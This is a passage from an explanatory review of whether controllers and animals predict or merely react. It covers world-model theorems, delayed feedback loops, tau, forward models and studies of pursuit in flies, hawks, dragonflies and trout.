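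The attributed model may also be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer must always attribute the same belief to it, however complicated the door's surroundings are. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose inner state changes as clues rule out suspects. The thermostat is much closer to the doorstop than to the detective, because the observer can attribute only two beliefs to it.

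For a homing device, the good set might contain every situation in which the target is within the sensor's view. If a regulating set exists, then for each sensor reading the observer can attribute to the device the belief that the target is somewhere from which the steering will keep it in view. This belief is about the target's present position. The model behind it also covers how targets move, but the observer supplies that part by writing down the equations of the chase. The theorem does not show that anything in the device predicts the target's movement.

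### World models in agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that can pursue a wide range of goals on request. It defines a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. An agent needs this kind of information to choose actions based on their likely outcomes.

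A goal may be to reach a certain state at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, and its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals it contains. Goals can also offer alternatives, as in the paper's example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent may fall short of the best possible agent by at most a fraction δ, called its failure rate. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n. It also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe them fully and get from any one to any other, and that the probabilities do not change.

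Researchers can then extract the world model from the agent's policy, the rule that determines its action from its goal and what has happened so far. They give the agent either-or goals and watch which alternative it pursues. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a button brings a lift. We tell a robot to step left or right and then press the button 100 times. Stepping left succeeds if the lift comes at most 60 times, and stepping right succeeds if it comes more often than that. We repeat this with higher numbers until the robot switches from right to left. If it switches at about 70, its choices imply a probability of about 0.7, and we didn't have to look inside the robot or test the button to find this out.

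The error in the extracted probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The error bound is 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201 for an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent that fails no more often than the best possible agent. If δ is 0.5, the bound at depth 201 is only 0.07. Even an agent that often fails must therefore encode an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. The result is weaker for rare events. At depth 51, the error for an event with a probability of 0.01 can be 0.02, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about it.

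Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents. The researchers still recovered the environment's transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The result does not apply to agents that handle only immediate goals. If an agent has one step in which to succeed, choosing action A over action B shows at most that A is no less likely to work. The probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about the size of any single transition probability. With a longer goal, the lift robot has to compare the button's success rate with a definite number, so its choice reveals much more about that rate.

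The theorem establishes that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. A table listing an action for every goal and every history would contain the same information without making any predictions.

### Regulation as simplification

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, measures a regulator's success by how much it simplifies what happens. A record of a room's temperature takes many bits to describe if the temperature follows the weather, and fewer if a thermostat keeps it steady. Δ is the number of bits by which the regulator shortens the shortest description of the record. M is the information that the regulator and its world share, measured as the number of bits we save in describing the world if we already know the regulator. Ruffini counts any positive M as a model.

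The theorem assumes that simpler explanations are more probable in advance. Given the regulated record, the probability of any particular pairing of world and regulator is then at most

C × 2^(M − Δ),

where C is a constant. If the regulator saves 20 bits and shares only 5 with its world, the second factor is about 1 in 33,000. Large savings therefore make it likely that the regulator shares a lot of information with its world.

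This result doesn't require perfect regulation or linear equations, but shared information is again a weak sense of "model". A key shares information with its lock because their shapes match, and a thermostat may share information with a room because its wiring suits the way heaters warm rooms, but neither has to predict anything.

### What the results require of feedback alone

A proportional heater meets Conant and Ashby's definition of a model because each room temperature determines one heat output. Their theorem gives no reason to think the heater contains anything more. The theorems of Virgo and colleagues and of Ruffini also apply to simple feedback systems, but they do not require any particular mechanism.

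Wentworth's conditions exclude the heater and the homing missile, because neither has to keep evidence for a task it will learn about later. The desert ant comes closer to meeting them, because it records its outward journey before it needs the result and may later use the record to run home or to return to a good feeding place.

The internal model principle applies to some systems that use only feedback. The integrating heater contains a model in the engineers' sense, yet it is still reactive, because past errors determine its memory and no part of it represents a future temperature. It would keep supplying 1,500 watts even if the cold were about to end. An internal model of this kind is therefore not evidence that a controller is prospective.

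In proportional navigation, the pursuer's heading can serve as the memory. Once the line of sight stops rotating, the pursuer holds its heading without any further signal. A steady heading is enough to match a target in steady motion, just as a constant 1,500 watts of heat is enough to offset steady cold. No separate part of the control circuit has to store the heading, and Wonham sees no need for a sharp distinction between a controller and the thing it controls. If the target kept circling, the pursuer would continually have new errors to correct.

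The result by Richens and colleagues is the most serious challenge to the idea that feedback without a world model could produce flexible behaviour. It applies to a robot that can carry out long sequences of tasks on request, but not to a missile with one goal or a thermostat whose dial only changes the desired temperature. Such a robot might still respond to each situation by a fixed rule, but the rule would have to encode the likely results of each action.

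## Delay, lead and forecasting

In the earlier shower example, the bather waits to feel the effect of each turn of the tap before making the next. A predator chasing prey cannot wait, so it corrects its course continuously, using sensory information that is always slightly out of date. The sensorimotor delay is the time between an event reaching the senses and the movement made in response. Márquez and Treviño put it at 150 to 250 milliseconds in people, while Martin, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey*, estimated 42 milliseconds for rainbow trout.

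During the delay, an animal may keep correcting an error it has already removed. *Oscillations and temporal signalling in cells* gives the example of a person who walks towards a mark, takes a moment to realise he has reached it, and so walks past it.

### What a late correction does

Let u be the error, K the gain and τ the delay. In the simplest delayed loop, the rate of correction is proportional to the error one delay ago:

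du/dt = −K u(t − τ).

The equation applies to more than steering. The paper on cells uses it as a simplified model of Hes1, a protein that represses its own production after a delay. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, sets out how the result depends on the gain multiplied by the delay, for a system that starts with a constant error:

- Up to 1/e, or about 0.37, the error dies away without overshooting.
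- Between 1/e and π/2, or about 1.57, the error swings from side to side, but the swings die away.
- Above π/2, the swings grow.

A smooth decay, u = e^(−rt), solves the equation only if K = re^(−rτ). The right-hand side has a maximum of 1/(eτ), at r = 1/τ, so no smooth decay is possible if the gain K is higher than that. A steady swing, u = cos ωt, solves the equation only if the delay is a quarter of a cycle and K = π/(2τ). The strongest correction then arrives just as the error reaches zero, and makes it grow in the opposite direction.

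With a delay of 42 milliseconds, the two limits are gains of about 8.8 and 37 per second. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, they fall to 1.8 and 7.9. The pursuer in the table has the shorter delay and starts pointing 10 degrees to the right of its target.

| Gain (per second) | Gain × delay | Heading relative to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.34 | Returns smoothly to the target |
| 24 | 1 | 5 degrees left after 84 ms, 2.4 degrees right after 183 ms, then smaller swings |
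| 48 | 2 | 15 degrees left after 63 ms, 21 degrees right after 142 ms, then larger swings |

A real chase is more complicated, because the target moves and the distance changes, but the same trade-off between speed and stability remains.

### Remedies that use only the present and the past

The simplest remedy is to lower the gain. This adds nothing to the system, so it requires no state that represents the future, but it slows the response. If the target's direction drifts steadily at 30 degrees per second, the pursuer's heading settles 30/K degrees behind it, where K is the gain. The lag is 3.4 degrees at a gain of 8.8 and 10 degrees at a gain of 3.

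Another remedy is derivative control, which makes a heater ease off in a fast-warming room. The system acts on

e + T de/dt,

where e is the error and T is a fixed time. Suppose the error is 4 degrees and is shrinking by 50 degrees per second. If T is 42 milliseconds, the sum is 1.9 degrees, so the system makes a gentler correction and is less likely to overshoot.

The sum equals the error that a straight-line extrapolation gives for a time T ahead. Åström and Murray (2020) describe it as a prediction in *Feedback Systems*, while FBSwiki's *PID Control*, a summary of the same material, says only that the controller acts "as if" it responded to a predicted output. The mechanism supports the more cautious wording, because an engineer can get the rate of change by subtracting a smoothed copy of the signal, which lags behind, from the signal itself. Åström and Murray describe a similar arrangement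 in the retina, where slower cells inhibit the light-sensing cones. When the light brightens, the cones respond strongly at first and then settle to a lower level.

Neither the circuit nor the retina needs a state that represents the future. Calling the sum a forecast would be more justified if the system also stored it and checked it against the error that later arrived.

Derivative control is of limited use, partly because it amplifies measurement noise. Åström and Murray cite a survey of power-station controllers in Guangdong in which only 3.7 per cent combined it with the usual proportional and integral terms. Derivative control can also make a delayed loop less stable. In the loop above, swings start to grow at a gain of 37 per second without it. Setting T to a quarter of the delay raises that limit to about 43, but setting T to the whole delay lowers it to about 22. Derivative control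 extrapolates the error in a straight line, so it ignores corrections already under way.

A steering rule can provide some of this benefit. *Hawks steer attacks using a guidance system tuned for close pursuit* found that simulated hawks using pure pursuit best matched real hawks when their delay was almost zero, which a real bird could achieve only by predicting. With proportional navigation, the best match had a realistic delay. Proportional navigation responds to the rotation of the line of sight, which already reflects how the angle to the target is changing, so a good match to pure pursuit without delay is weak evidence that hawks forecast.

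### Tau and the time left

The optical variable tau gives the time a gap would take to close at its current speed. The psychologist David Lee introduced it in 1976 to explain how drivers brake.

If a car is at distance d from an obstacle, moving at speed v and slowing at a rate a, then tau is d/v and changes at the rate

−1 + ad/v².

To stop exactly at an obstacle a distance d away, a car moving at speed v must decelerate at v²/(2d). At that deceleration, tau, the time the car would take to reach the obstacle at its current speed, falls by half a second per second. A driver can therefore brake harder when tau falls faster than this and ease off when it falls more slowly, without knowing the distance or the speed, or predicting where the car will stop.

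Tau can also trigger an action early enough to allow for a delay. Suppose a diving seabird takes 0.2 seconds to respond and fold its wings. If its speed is steady and it begins responding when tau is 0.2 seconds, its wings will be folded when it reaches the water. Natural selection could set that threshold, and the bird would need no other estimate of the future.

Continuous control by tau is harder. Brouwer, Brenner and Smeets (2003), in *When Is Behavioral Data Evidence for a Control Theory?*, point out that an animal would apparently have to predict future values of tau, because measuring it and moving the muscles both take time. If the closing speed is constant, tau falls by one second per second, so the animal could predict it with a fixed offset, but that offset will be wrong if the speed changes.

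One theory holds that people intercept a target by keeping two taus in a constant ratio. Lee and others had found that the taus of different gaps, such as hand to goal and hand to target, formed nearly straight lines when plotted against each other. To examine the theory, Brouwer and colleagues simulated hand movements that are planned in advance and never adjusted. The plots were again nearly straight, with average fits of 0.993 and 0.951 for the two pairs of taus studied, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.983 and 0.985 in the human data. Brouwer and colleagues accepted that people do adjust their movements along the way, but the straight lines do not show that people use tau to do so.

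Márquez and Treviño conclude that tau is neither necessary nor sufficient for judging time to contact. For example, it fails when a target crosses the field of view without its image growing, and people then use other cues.

A bird that folds its wings when tau reaches a fixed value is only reacting. If it also used tau to decide whether it had time to do something else first, it would be using tau as an estimate of when contact will happen.

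### Estimating what the senses have not yet shown

A system can instead extrapolate the target's motion. If x is the target's position and v its velocity, its estimated present position is

x(t − τ) + τ v(t − τ).

A mouse running at 2 metres per second covers 8.4 cm in 42 milliseconds, so a cat that sees with that delay would see the mouse 8.4 cm behind its true position. In forecast-guided control, the cat adds the missing 8.4 cm, which gives it an inner state that stands for where the mouse is now, before its senses have registered the mouse there.

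Extrapolation is especially useful when an animal cannot correct a movement once it has begun. Martin and colleagues cite salamanders that shoot their tongues at flies and archerfish that spit at insects. Both aim at where the prey will be. People also seem to allow for gravity. Márquez and Treviño report that people predict a target's motion better when it accelerates as a falling object does, particularly while the target is hidden. In their first months, infants can anticipate the reappearance of a hidden object.

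Extrapolation fails for at least one delay after a sudden turn. If the mouse turns at a right angle, the cat's estimate 42 milliseconds later is almost 12 cm from the mouse's true position. Without extrapolation, the error would be 8.4 cm.

The equations alone may not show whether a system forecasts. Martin and colleagues note that extrapolating the rotation rate of the line of sight is mathematically a form of derivative control. An animal with a separate estimate of its prey's position can do more, since it could use the same estimate to guide its eyes, time its bite and stay on course when the prey runs behind a bush.

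Even a perfect estimate of the target's position doesn't account for the pursuer's own recent movements. A forward model accounts for them by predicting the result of a movement from the command that produces it. The brain sends the command to the muscles and a copy to the model. In a version that Daniel Wolpert and colleagues proposed in 1995, the model combines this copy with an estimate of the body's current state to predict the resulting sensory feedback.

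The delayed loop shows why this helps. If c is the rate of correction, the present error is the sensed error plus everything the system has done since:

u(t) = u(t − τ) + ∫ c(s) ds, from t − τ to t.

A system that stores its commands from the last 42 milliseconds can calculate this sum and set c to −K times the result. The loop then becomes du/dt = −K u(t), which has no delay, so the error decays smoothly at any gain. For example, the pursuer with a gain of 24 that starts 10 degrees off target still sees an error of 10 degrees after 42 milliseconds. But its forward model estimates the error at about 3.7 degrees, so it turns more gently and does not overshoot.

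The model does not have to be exact. If it has the delay right but underestimates the pursuer's turning by a fifth, the pursuer in effect responds to 80 per cent of the present error and 20 per cent of the old one, and any swings still die away, whatever the gain. If it underestimates the turning by more than half, a high enough gain makes the swings grow again.

An animal chasing moving prey could combine both kinds of estimate by starting from where it last saw the prey, adding the prey's expected movement and subtracting its own. Martin and colleagues propose that trout do this. In their simulations, the pursuer did best when it forecast ahead by about the length of its delay.

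The Smith predictor, an engineering device from 1957, adds a way to check the forward model. It keeps a delayed copy of each prediction and compares that copy with the feedback when it arrives. A mismatch means either that the model is wrong or that something other than the system's own action has changed the error.

In vertebrates, the cerebellum is the most likely place for such models. It receives copies of motor commands, and damage to it disrupts timing and the smooth tracking of moving targets. The 1943 essay describes patients whose hands swung more and more as they tried to drink. A delayed loop might behave this way if it lost its forward model, though swinging can have other causes.

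A forward model is much like the desert ant's home vector. Both keep a total of the system's own movements, which stands in for something the system cannot yet sense. Both can be wrong, as when a runner slips on ice and her legs don't carry her as far as the model predicts. There is therefore good reason to say that a forward model represents the body's state before sensory feedback arrives.

The most demanding remedy is to simulate a whole course of action. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions, and use it to try out alternatives. A pursuer facing a wall could simulate going straight ahead and find that it hits the wall, then simulate going through the gap. While doing so, it would have to hold back its movements, start from imagined states instead of sensed ones, and remember the results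 well enough to compare them. Some cognitive scientists think that thought developed when brains that already predicted the effects of movements began to run those predictions without moving. The states in such a simulation clearly stand for possible futures, including ones that never happen.

### Running ahead without forecasting

A system leads a target when it heads for, or is already at, a place the target has not yet reached. Unlike forecasting, leading does not require an internal state that represents the target's future position. Deviated pursuit and proportional navigation, for example, both work without one.

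A baseball fielder can reach a landing place in a similar way. Stepp and Turvey (2009), in *On strong anticipation*, describe a strategy in which the fielder runs so that the ball's image rises at a constant rate on an imaginary vertical screen. Suppose a ball flies for F seconds, moving horizontally at speed w, and ignore air resistance. At time t its height is ½gt(F − t), and its horizontal distance from the landing place is w(F − t). Seen from the landing place, the height of its image is proportional to the first divided by the second, which is

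gt/(2w).

If a fielder is standing where a fly ball will land, the tangent of the ball's elevation angle grows at a steady rate. If the growth speeds up, the ball will land behind the fielder, who should run back. If it slows down, the ball will land in front. A fielder who keeps correcting this way reaches the landing point without having worked out where it is.

Stepp and Turvey also discuss a stranger case, called anticipating synchronization, in which a follower goes through a leader's movements before the leader does. The leader x and the follower y obey

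dx/dt = f(x) and dy/dt = f(y) + k[x − y(t − τ)].

The follower compares the leader's present state, x(t), with its own state one delay earlier, y(t − τ). If it removes the difference, y(t) equals x(t + τ), so the follower is ahead of the leader by exactly τ.

Suppose the leader moves at 2 metres per second, the follower would move at the same speed on its own, and the delay is half a second. The distance between the follower and the place the leader will reach in half a second obeys the delayed loop described above, with gain k. If k is below 3.1 per second, the follower settles one metre ahead of the leader. Experimenters have seen the same effect in a pair of lasers whose light varies chaotically. The receiving laser ran ahead of the transmitting one, although signals passed only from transmitter to receiver.

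In one of Stepp and Turvey's simulations, the follower made a large error when the leader abruptly changed course. The error resembled a false prediction, even though the follower's equation contains only present and past values.

### Whether built-in anticipation is prediction

The biologist Robert Rosen would have called such a follower anticipatory only if it contained a predictive model. In *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*, Soto-Astorga and Letelier summarise his definition of an anticipatory system as one that has a model of itself or its surroundings and changes its state now according to what the model predicts. The model must run faster than the events it models, or its predictions will arrive too late. Louie (2010) stresses in *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems* that this definition does not require the future to cause the present. The system acts on a prediction that already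 exists. On this view, ordinary feedback loops are reactive.

Daniel Dubois called anticipation "weak" when it comes from a model and "strong" when it comes from the system itself. The names may mislead, since the weak kind is the one that requires an inner model. Stepp and Turvey count the fielder and the follower as examples of strong anticipation and think that many living things work this way. Riegler, in *The Role of Anticipation in Cognition*, uses the idea to explain anticipation in animals that we would not credit with models of themselves.

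Part of the case for strong anticipation is that anticipation is so common in the body. Cortisol levels rise in the hours before a person wakes, and body temperature rises on a different schedule. Organs and even single cells have their own daily schedules. Stepp and Turvey find it implausible that each of them has a model of the day, and show that several followers can run ahead of one leader by different amounts. They have a similar worry about forward models of movement, because delays occur at every level from muscles down to single nerve connections, and a model at each level would be very complicated.

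Defenders of internal models can answer that some anticipation continues without a signal to follow. Many daily rhythms persist in constant darkness, and a person can plan a route with her eyes shut. Stepp and Turvey reply that a simulated follower also keeps time for a while after losing its leader and then drifts, and they compare this with the fading rhythm of a duckweed. The reply is reasonable for the duckweed, but planning a route can involve comparing two routes before taking either, which is very different from keeping time for a while after a signal stops.

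Their claim that the follower needs no model is also open to doubt. In most of their examples the follower obeys the same equation as the leader, as when both move at 2 metres per second, and a control engineer could call that an internal model. They do show a simple oscillator anticipating a chaotic system unlike it, but they also report that mismatches between the two make the anticipation less reliable.

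Some of this dispute is about words. Stepp and Turvey accept that strong anticipation is purely reactive at some level, and add that one could say the same of a system with a predictive model, since its parts also respond only to present causes. It is more useful to ask how the system uses its states. The follower's present state matches the leader's future, but if nothing relies on that match, the follower is only running ahead of the leader. If an animal had such a follower in its brain and used the follower's state to prepare for what the leader was about to do, that state would be a forecast, even though the circuit was the same.

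### Why a forecast is not a goal

Suppose a robot predicts where a rolling ball will be and steers towards that place. If an engineer reverses the sign of one gain, the robot makes the same forecast but steers away. The forecast therefore cannot be what made reaching the ball the robot's goal. Similarly, a mouse fleeing a cat might forecast the cat's path as well as the cat forecasts the mouse's.

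A system with a forward model does not necessarily represent a goal. A robot that predicts both its own path and the ball's can work out that it will touch the ball in a third of a second. A driver skidding towards a lamp-post can make the same kind of prediction, but hitting the lamp-post is not his goal. To represent a goal, a system needs a state that specifies what it is to bring about, as a thermostat's stored setting might, and not just one that describes what will happen.

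Outcome-guided choice requires more than forecasting, because the choice must also depend on the outcome's current value. A cat could forecast a mouse's path perfectly while following a fixed rule to run towards the predicted place. Under that rule, it would still chase the mouse even if mice had recently made it ill.

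## Feedback and forecasting in pursuit and interception

A cat that runs toward a point ahead of a mouse may be forecasting where the mouse will be, or it may be following a feedback rule that produces the same path. To find out which, researchers usually film a chase and simulate the pursuer. They start it where the real animal started, steer it by a candidate rule, and measure how far its path strays from the animal's. A close fit is good evidence for a rule only if other plausible rules fit worse, so it matters which rules the researchers compared and how the target moved.

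### Flies that steer by feedback

Fabian and colleagues filmed two species of predatory fly at 1,000 frames per second. The North American robber fly is 6 mm long and waits on a perch for insects to cross the open sky. The Mediterranean killer fly is 4 mm long, sees less sharply, and often hunts among leaves at much shorter range. A motor pulled beads past both species in a straight line. For less predictable targets, an experimenter also waved a bead on a stick in front of the robber flies and released fruit flies near the killer flies.

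Under pure pursuit, a fly should turn faster the further its target is from straight ahead. But in both robber flies and killer flies, the angle to the target explained at most 4 per cent of the variation in how fast they turned. The rotation of the line of sight, which drives proportional navigation, explained 59 per cent for robber flies chasing erratic beads and 57 to 65 per cent for killer flies. It explained only 23 per cent when robber flies chased beads moving in a straight line. The line of sight rotates slowly in those chases, so small tracking errors can hide the effect.

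The best-fitting value of N, the constant that multiplies the rotation of the line of sight, was about 3 for robber flies, with a delay of 28 milliseconds, and about 1.5 for killer flies, with a delay of 18 milliseconds. When the researchers fitted N to each flight, a simulated robber fly chasing a bead moving in a straight line was on average 6 mm from the real fly's path. Some of these attacks began almost 80 cm from the target.

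The killer fly's N of 1.5 seems to suit its short attack range. A larger N straightens the path sooner, but killer flies attacked from so close that their line of sight to a straight-moving bead rotated at about 330 degrees per second, ten times as fast as the robber flies'. When Fabian and colleagues gave simulated killer flies the robber fly's settings, the simulated flies overcorrected and took longer routes.

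These results are strong evidence against pure pursuit. They also count against deviated pursuit, in which the fly would keep a fixed angle ahead of its target, although the margin was small for killer flies. The researchers did not simulate a forecasting rule, so their results are not evidence against forecasting. They preferred proportional navigation because it is simple and fits well, but they accepted that a fly might use an internal model to keep its eyes on the target and then steer by how fast its gaze rotates.

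*Avoiding obstacles while intercepting a moving target* (Fabian, Sumner and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment on what robber flies do when they lose sight of the target. A black bar held between the fly and the bead's path hid the bead for part of 17 flights. The flies continued six of seven attacks when the bar was 2.5 cm wide, but gave up all ten when it was 5 cm wide. The flies that continued had lost sight of the bead for 60 to 72 milliseconds, and those that gave up for an average of 164 milliseconds.

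A robber fly already close to a collision course can get through a 70-millisecond gap in its view of the bead without a forecast, by holding its heading. The flies gave up during longer gaps. Since the bead moved at a steady speed, a fly that could keep track of it while it was hidden might have continued. Their giving up therefore suggests that robber flies do not track hidden prey for long. However, the wider bar that caused the longer gaps was also a bigger obstacle, which may have deterred them.

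The flies that continued also steered around the bar, which proportional navigation alone could not explain. The researchers added a second feedback rule to the simulation, in which the fly turns away from an obstacle more quickly when the obstacle's image expands more quickly. This raised the share of time that the gap between the simulated and real flies was within 5 per cent of the distance flown from 39 to 79 per cent. The flies could therefore make this detour by combining two reactions, without planning a route.

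### Hawks chasing a lure

*Hawks steer attacks using a guidance system tuned for close pursuit* tested steering rules on five Harris's hawks chasing a food lure across a field. A winch pulled the lure around pulleys in a zigzag, typically at about 7 metres per second. The experimenters chose at random among 16 possible courses and laid dummy lines so that the hawks could not see which one the lure would follow. They analysed ten flights by each bird.

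They compared pure pursuit and proportional navigation with a rule that adds the two together:

turn rate = kδ + N dλ/dt,

where δ is the angle from the hawk's heading to the lure and dλ/dt is the rotation rate of the line of sight. For pure pursuit and proportional navigation, the researchers chose the best gain and delay for every flight separately, which meant fitting 100 numbers for each rule. The simulated hawk was then typically 46 cm from the real one under pure pursuit and 51 cm under proportional navigation. Under the mixed rule, the typical distance was 34 cm, although the researchers used the same three numbers for all 50 flights.

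The uncertainty ranges for these distances overlap, so the mixed rule's main advantage is that it fits about as well or better with far fewer parameters. The best-fitting values were 1.2 per second for k, 0.7 for N and 90 milliseconds for the delay. A hawk would need only recent input to follow this rule.

A low gain (N) may suit hawks chasing their usual prey. In an example from the hawk experiment, a simulated pursuer using proportional navigation caught the zigzagging lure soonest with N at 1. In an example from a falcon experiment, where the target turned more gently, the best value was 3. With a high N, each sudden turn by a hare would make the hawk turn more, which could throw it off course.

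### Dragonflies that steady their gaze

Dragonflies provide the best-known evidence for internal models in hunting insects. They catch about 95 per cent of the prey they chase, usually within half a second. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2014, Matteo Mischiati, Anthony Leonardo and colleagues attached reflective markers to dragonflies' heads and bodies and filmed the insects chasing fruit flies and beads. They also calculated how the prey's image moved across the dragonfly's eye, according to the University of Maryland's *Alumnus Matteo Mischiati is lead author of sensorimotor control study in Nature*.

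A dragonfly sees most sharply with a small region near the top of its eye. Turns of its body and shaking from its wingbeats can move the prey's image out of that region. *Active head control and its role in steering during dragonfly interception flights*, an earlier conference report by Mischiati, Lin and colleagues, found that the prey's direction varied by about 13 degrees relative to the body but only 5 degrees relative to the head, because the head turned to counter the body's movements with almost no delay. *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*, a review, puts the lag in tracking the prey at about 4 milliseconds.

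The dragonfly turns its head too quickly to be reacting to the sight of the image slipping. A forward model might predict how the body will move, or sense organs might detect the body's movement directly and trigger a fast reflex in the neck. The conference report left both possibilities open.

Further analysis favoured prediction. According to the review, the dragonfly's head also cancelled the drift that arises when dragonfly and prey move past each other. Sensing body rotation would not be enough for this, because the drift also depends on the prey's distance and movement. The review suggests that the dragonfly combines a forward model of its own flight with an estimate of the prey's motion. A simpler mechanism might explain some of the cancellation, since a head that kept turning at its recent rate would cancel any steady drift.

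Mischiati and colleagues also concluded that internal models drive most of the dragonfly's steering, partly because most of its turns did not follow any change in the prey's motion. That pattern is weak evidence on its own, because in the worked chase a pursuer using proportional navigation turned through 43 degrees although its target never changed course.

The kind of turn the dragonfly makes is more informative. The dragonfly lines its body up with the prey's flight path and approaches from below, where the prey is less likely to see it. Proportional navigation does not explain this alignment. However, the review reports that hundreds of flight paths fit several other strategies as well as they fit proportional navigation. The evidence for prediction is therefore stronger for the dragonfly's head movements than for its route.

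Prediction and feedback may work together, as they do in the Smith predictor. Leonardo told HHMI, the research institute where he worked, that the angle between the dragonfly's head and body tracks the prey's expected movement. If the prey moves unexpectedly, its image slips out of the sharpest part of the dragonfly's eye, and the dragonfly can react.

Wiederman, Fabian and colleagues (2017), in *A predictive focus of gain modulation encodes target trajectories in insect vision*, studied dragonfly neurons that respond to small moving targets. As a target moved, the neurons became more sensitive just ahead of it and less sensitive elsewhere. If the target disappeared, the sensitive region spread forward along its path. This pattern of sensitivity depends on where the target is likely to appear next and would be wrong if the target had turned, so it is a good candidate for a representation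 of a future position. However, we would also need to know how the dragonfly uses it when it flies or moves its head.

### Why smooth paths cannot settle the question

When a target moves smoothly, slightly outdated information is still nearly correct. In the first second of the worked chase, the line of sight's rotation slows from 5.7 to 4.5 degrees per second. A pursuer with a 42-millisecond delay would misjudge the rate by only about 0.05 degrees per second. Forecasting the present rate would hardly change its path, so an observer could not tell from the film whether the pursuer was forecasting.

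A predator's delay matters when its prey turns suddenly. If prey moving at 60 cm per second turns by 35 degrees, then 42 milliseconds later it is 1.4 cm to the side of its original path. A predator with a 42-millisecond delay is only then seeing the turn begin. With ordinary feedback, the predator responds to this delayed view, but if it forecasts, it can combine the prey's new speed and direction with the known delay and head for where the prey is now.

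If no cue precedes the turn, both predators continue on their old course for the first 42 milliseconds. They differ in the next few hundredths of a second, when a predator using feedback alone must either turn slowly or risk overcorrecting.

*Reversals in Movement Direction in Locomotor Interception of Uniformly Moving Targets* similarly argues that people who keep a nearly constant angle to a target may not be using a rule to keep it constant. More direct evidence comes from disturbing the angle and observing how they restore it.

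The time left before contact also matters. A robber fly that attacks from 40 cm away at its usual speed takes about half a second to reach its prey. That is twenty times its delay, so it can make many corrections. If prey turns when only two delays remain before contact, a predator has time for very few.

### Trout and virtual prey

Martin and colleagues designed an experiment around such late turns. They projected a small dark spot onto a screen above young rainbow trout in a tank of flowing water. The spot moved in a straight line at 22 to 106 cm per second until it was close to the fish, then turned by 26 to 45 degrees. In some trials it turned back the other way 50 milliseconds later. The fish tried to suck the spot in as if it were food.

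The researchers analysed 112 attacks and found that the fish began to change course 42 milliseconds after the spot turned. In about 92 per cent of attacks, the fish came within 1.5 cm of the spot. Trout that strike at real prey from further away than this are more likely to miss than to catch it.

To see how the fish managed this, Martin and colleagues simulated each attack from the moment the spot turned. They gave the simulated fish the real fish's starting position, heading and speed, and let one of three rules control its turning. For each rule, they chose one gain and used it for all 112 attacks.

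| Rule | What sets the turn rate | What the simulated fish did |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional navigation | Rotation of the line of sight 42 ms ago | Turned too slowly at low gain and overcorrected at high gain |
| Predictive proportional navigation | Rotation of the line of sight, extrapolated to the present | Did better, but was still too slow in some attacks and overcorrected in others |
| Predictive pursuit | Angle between the fish's heading and the prey's estimated present direction | Turned quickly without overcorrecting, and matched the real fish's accuracy |

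Predictive pursuit gets its estimate by extrapolating the prey's motion and allowing for the fish's own. If the estimated direction is θ̂ and the fish's heading is h, then

turn rate = k(θ̂ − h).

Suppose the fish sees prey 5 cm straight ahead, moving sideways at 34 cm per second, while it swims forwards at 40 cm per second. In 42 milliseconds, the prey moves 1.4 cm sideways and the fish 1.7 cm forwards. The prey should now be 3.3 cm ahead and 1.4 cm to the side, about 23 degrees off the fish's heading. Under ordinary pure pursuit with the same delay, the fish would not turn yet, because it still sees the prey straight ahead.

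The simulated fish using either form of proportional navigation missed by significantly more than the real fish. With predictive pursuit, the difference was not significant. Predictive pursuit also helped explain which attacks succeeded and which failed.

The researchers found another sign of prediction when they fitted ordinary proportional navigation to successive 10-millisecond slices of the attacks. The fish's gain seemed to be high just after they first responded to the turn, then lower over the next tenth of a second. A fixed gain would not produce this apparent drop, but forecasting would, because a forecasting fish's estimate of the prey's position changes a lot as soon as it sees the new direction, even though the prey's image has barely moved.

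The middle rule in the table extrapolates only the rotation of the line of sight, which makes it a form of derivative control. The researchers also tried a version with two separately adjustable gains, which did only a little better. These results count against one of the simplest ways the fish could deal with the delay without representing the prey's position.

Extrapolating that quantity is a problem because it mixes the prey's movement with the fish's own. The fish can use the commands it sent to its muscles to estimate its own recent movement, but it has to work out the prey's movement from what it sees. Predictive pursuit estimates each separately. Martin and colleagues suggest that the cerebellum supplies the forward model of the fish's own movement, although they did not record from the brain.

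In further simulations, predictive pursuit worked well over a wide range of gains. Against either form of proportional navigation, the prey did best by turning about two delays, or roughly 84 milliseconds, before contact. Against predictive pursuit, the best time to turn was about 42 milliseconds before contact, and even then the predator missed by less.

Forecasting much further ahead than the delay made the simulated fish worse at catching prey. When the fish is about to reach its prey, steering towards where the prey will be in half a second turns it off a course that would have led to a catch. Monkeys may look further ahead than the fish. Martin and colleagues cite a joystick experiment in which macaques seemed to steer towards where a target would be about 800 milliseconds later.

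This experiment is the strongest evidence here that an animal's steering depends on a forecast, because it compared forecasting with feedback in a situation where the two should lead to different paths. One weakness is that the researchers did not mark the fish, so they could be sure only that at least seven individuals had attacked. Another is that the simulated fish had perfect information about its own recent movement, which a real fish would not have.

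The trout results do not show that flies and hawks forecast too. A robber fly usually has more time to correct its course, and a hawk may do well enough by following close behind its prey. But the good fits for those animals are not evidence against forecasting, because those studies did not test a rule like predictive pursuit.

### How people catch a fly ball

The physicist Seville Chapman proposed in 1968 that baseball fielders run so as to keep the ball's image rising at a steady rate. This strategy is called optical acceleration cancellation because the fielder's running cancels any acceleration of the image.

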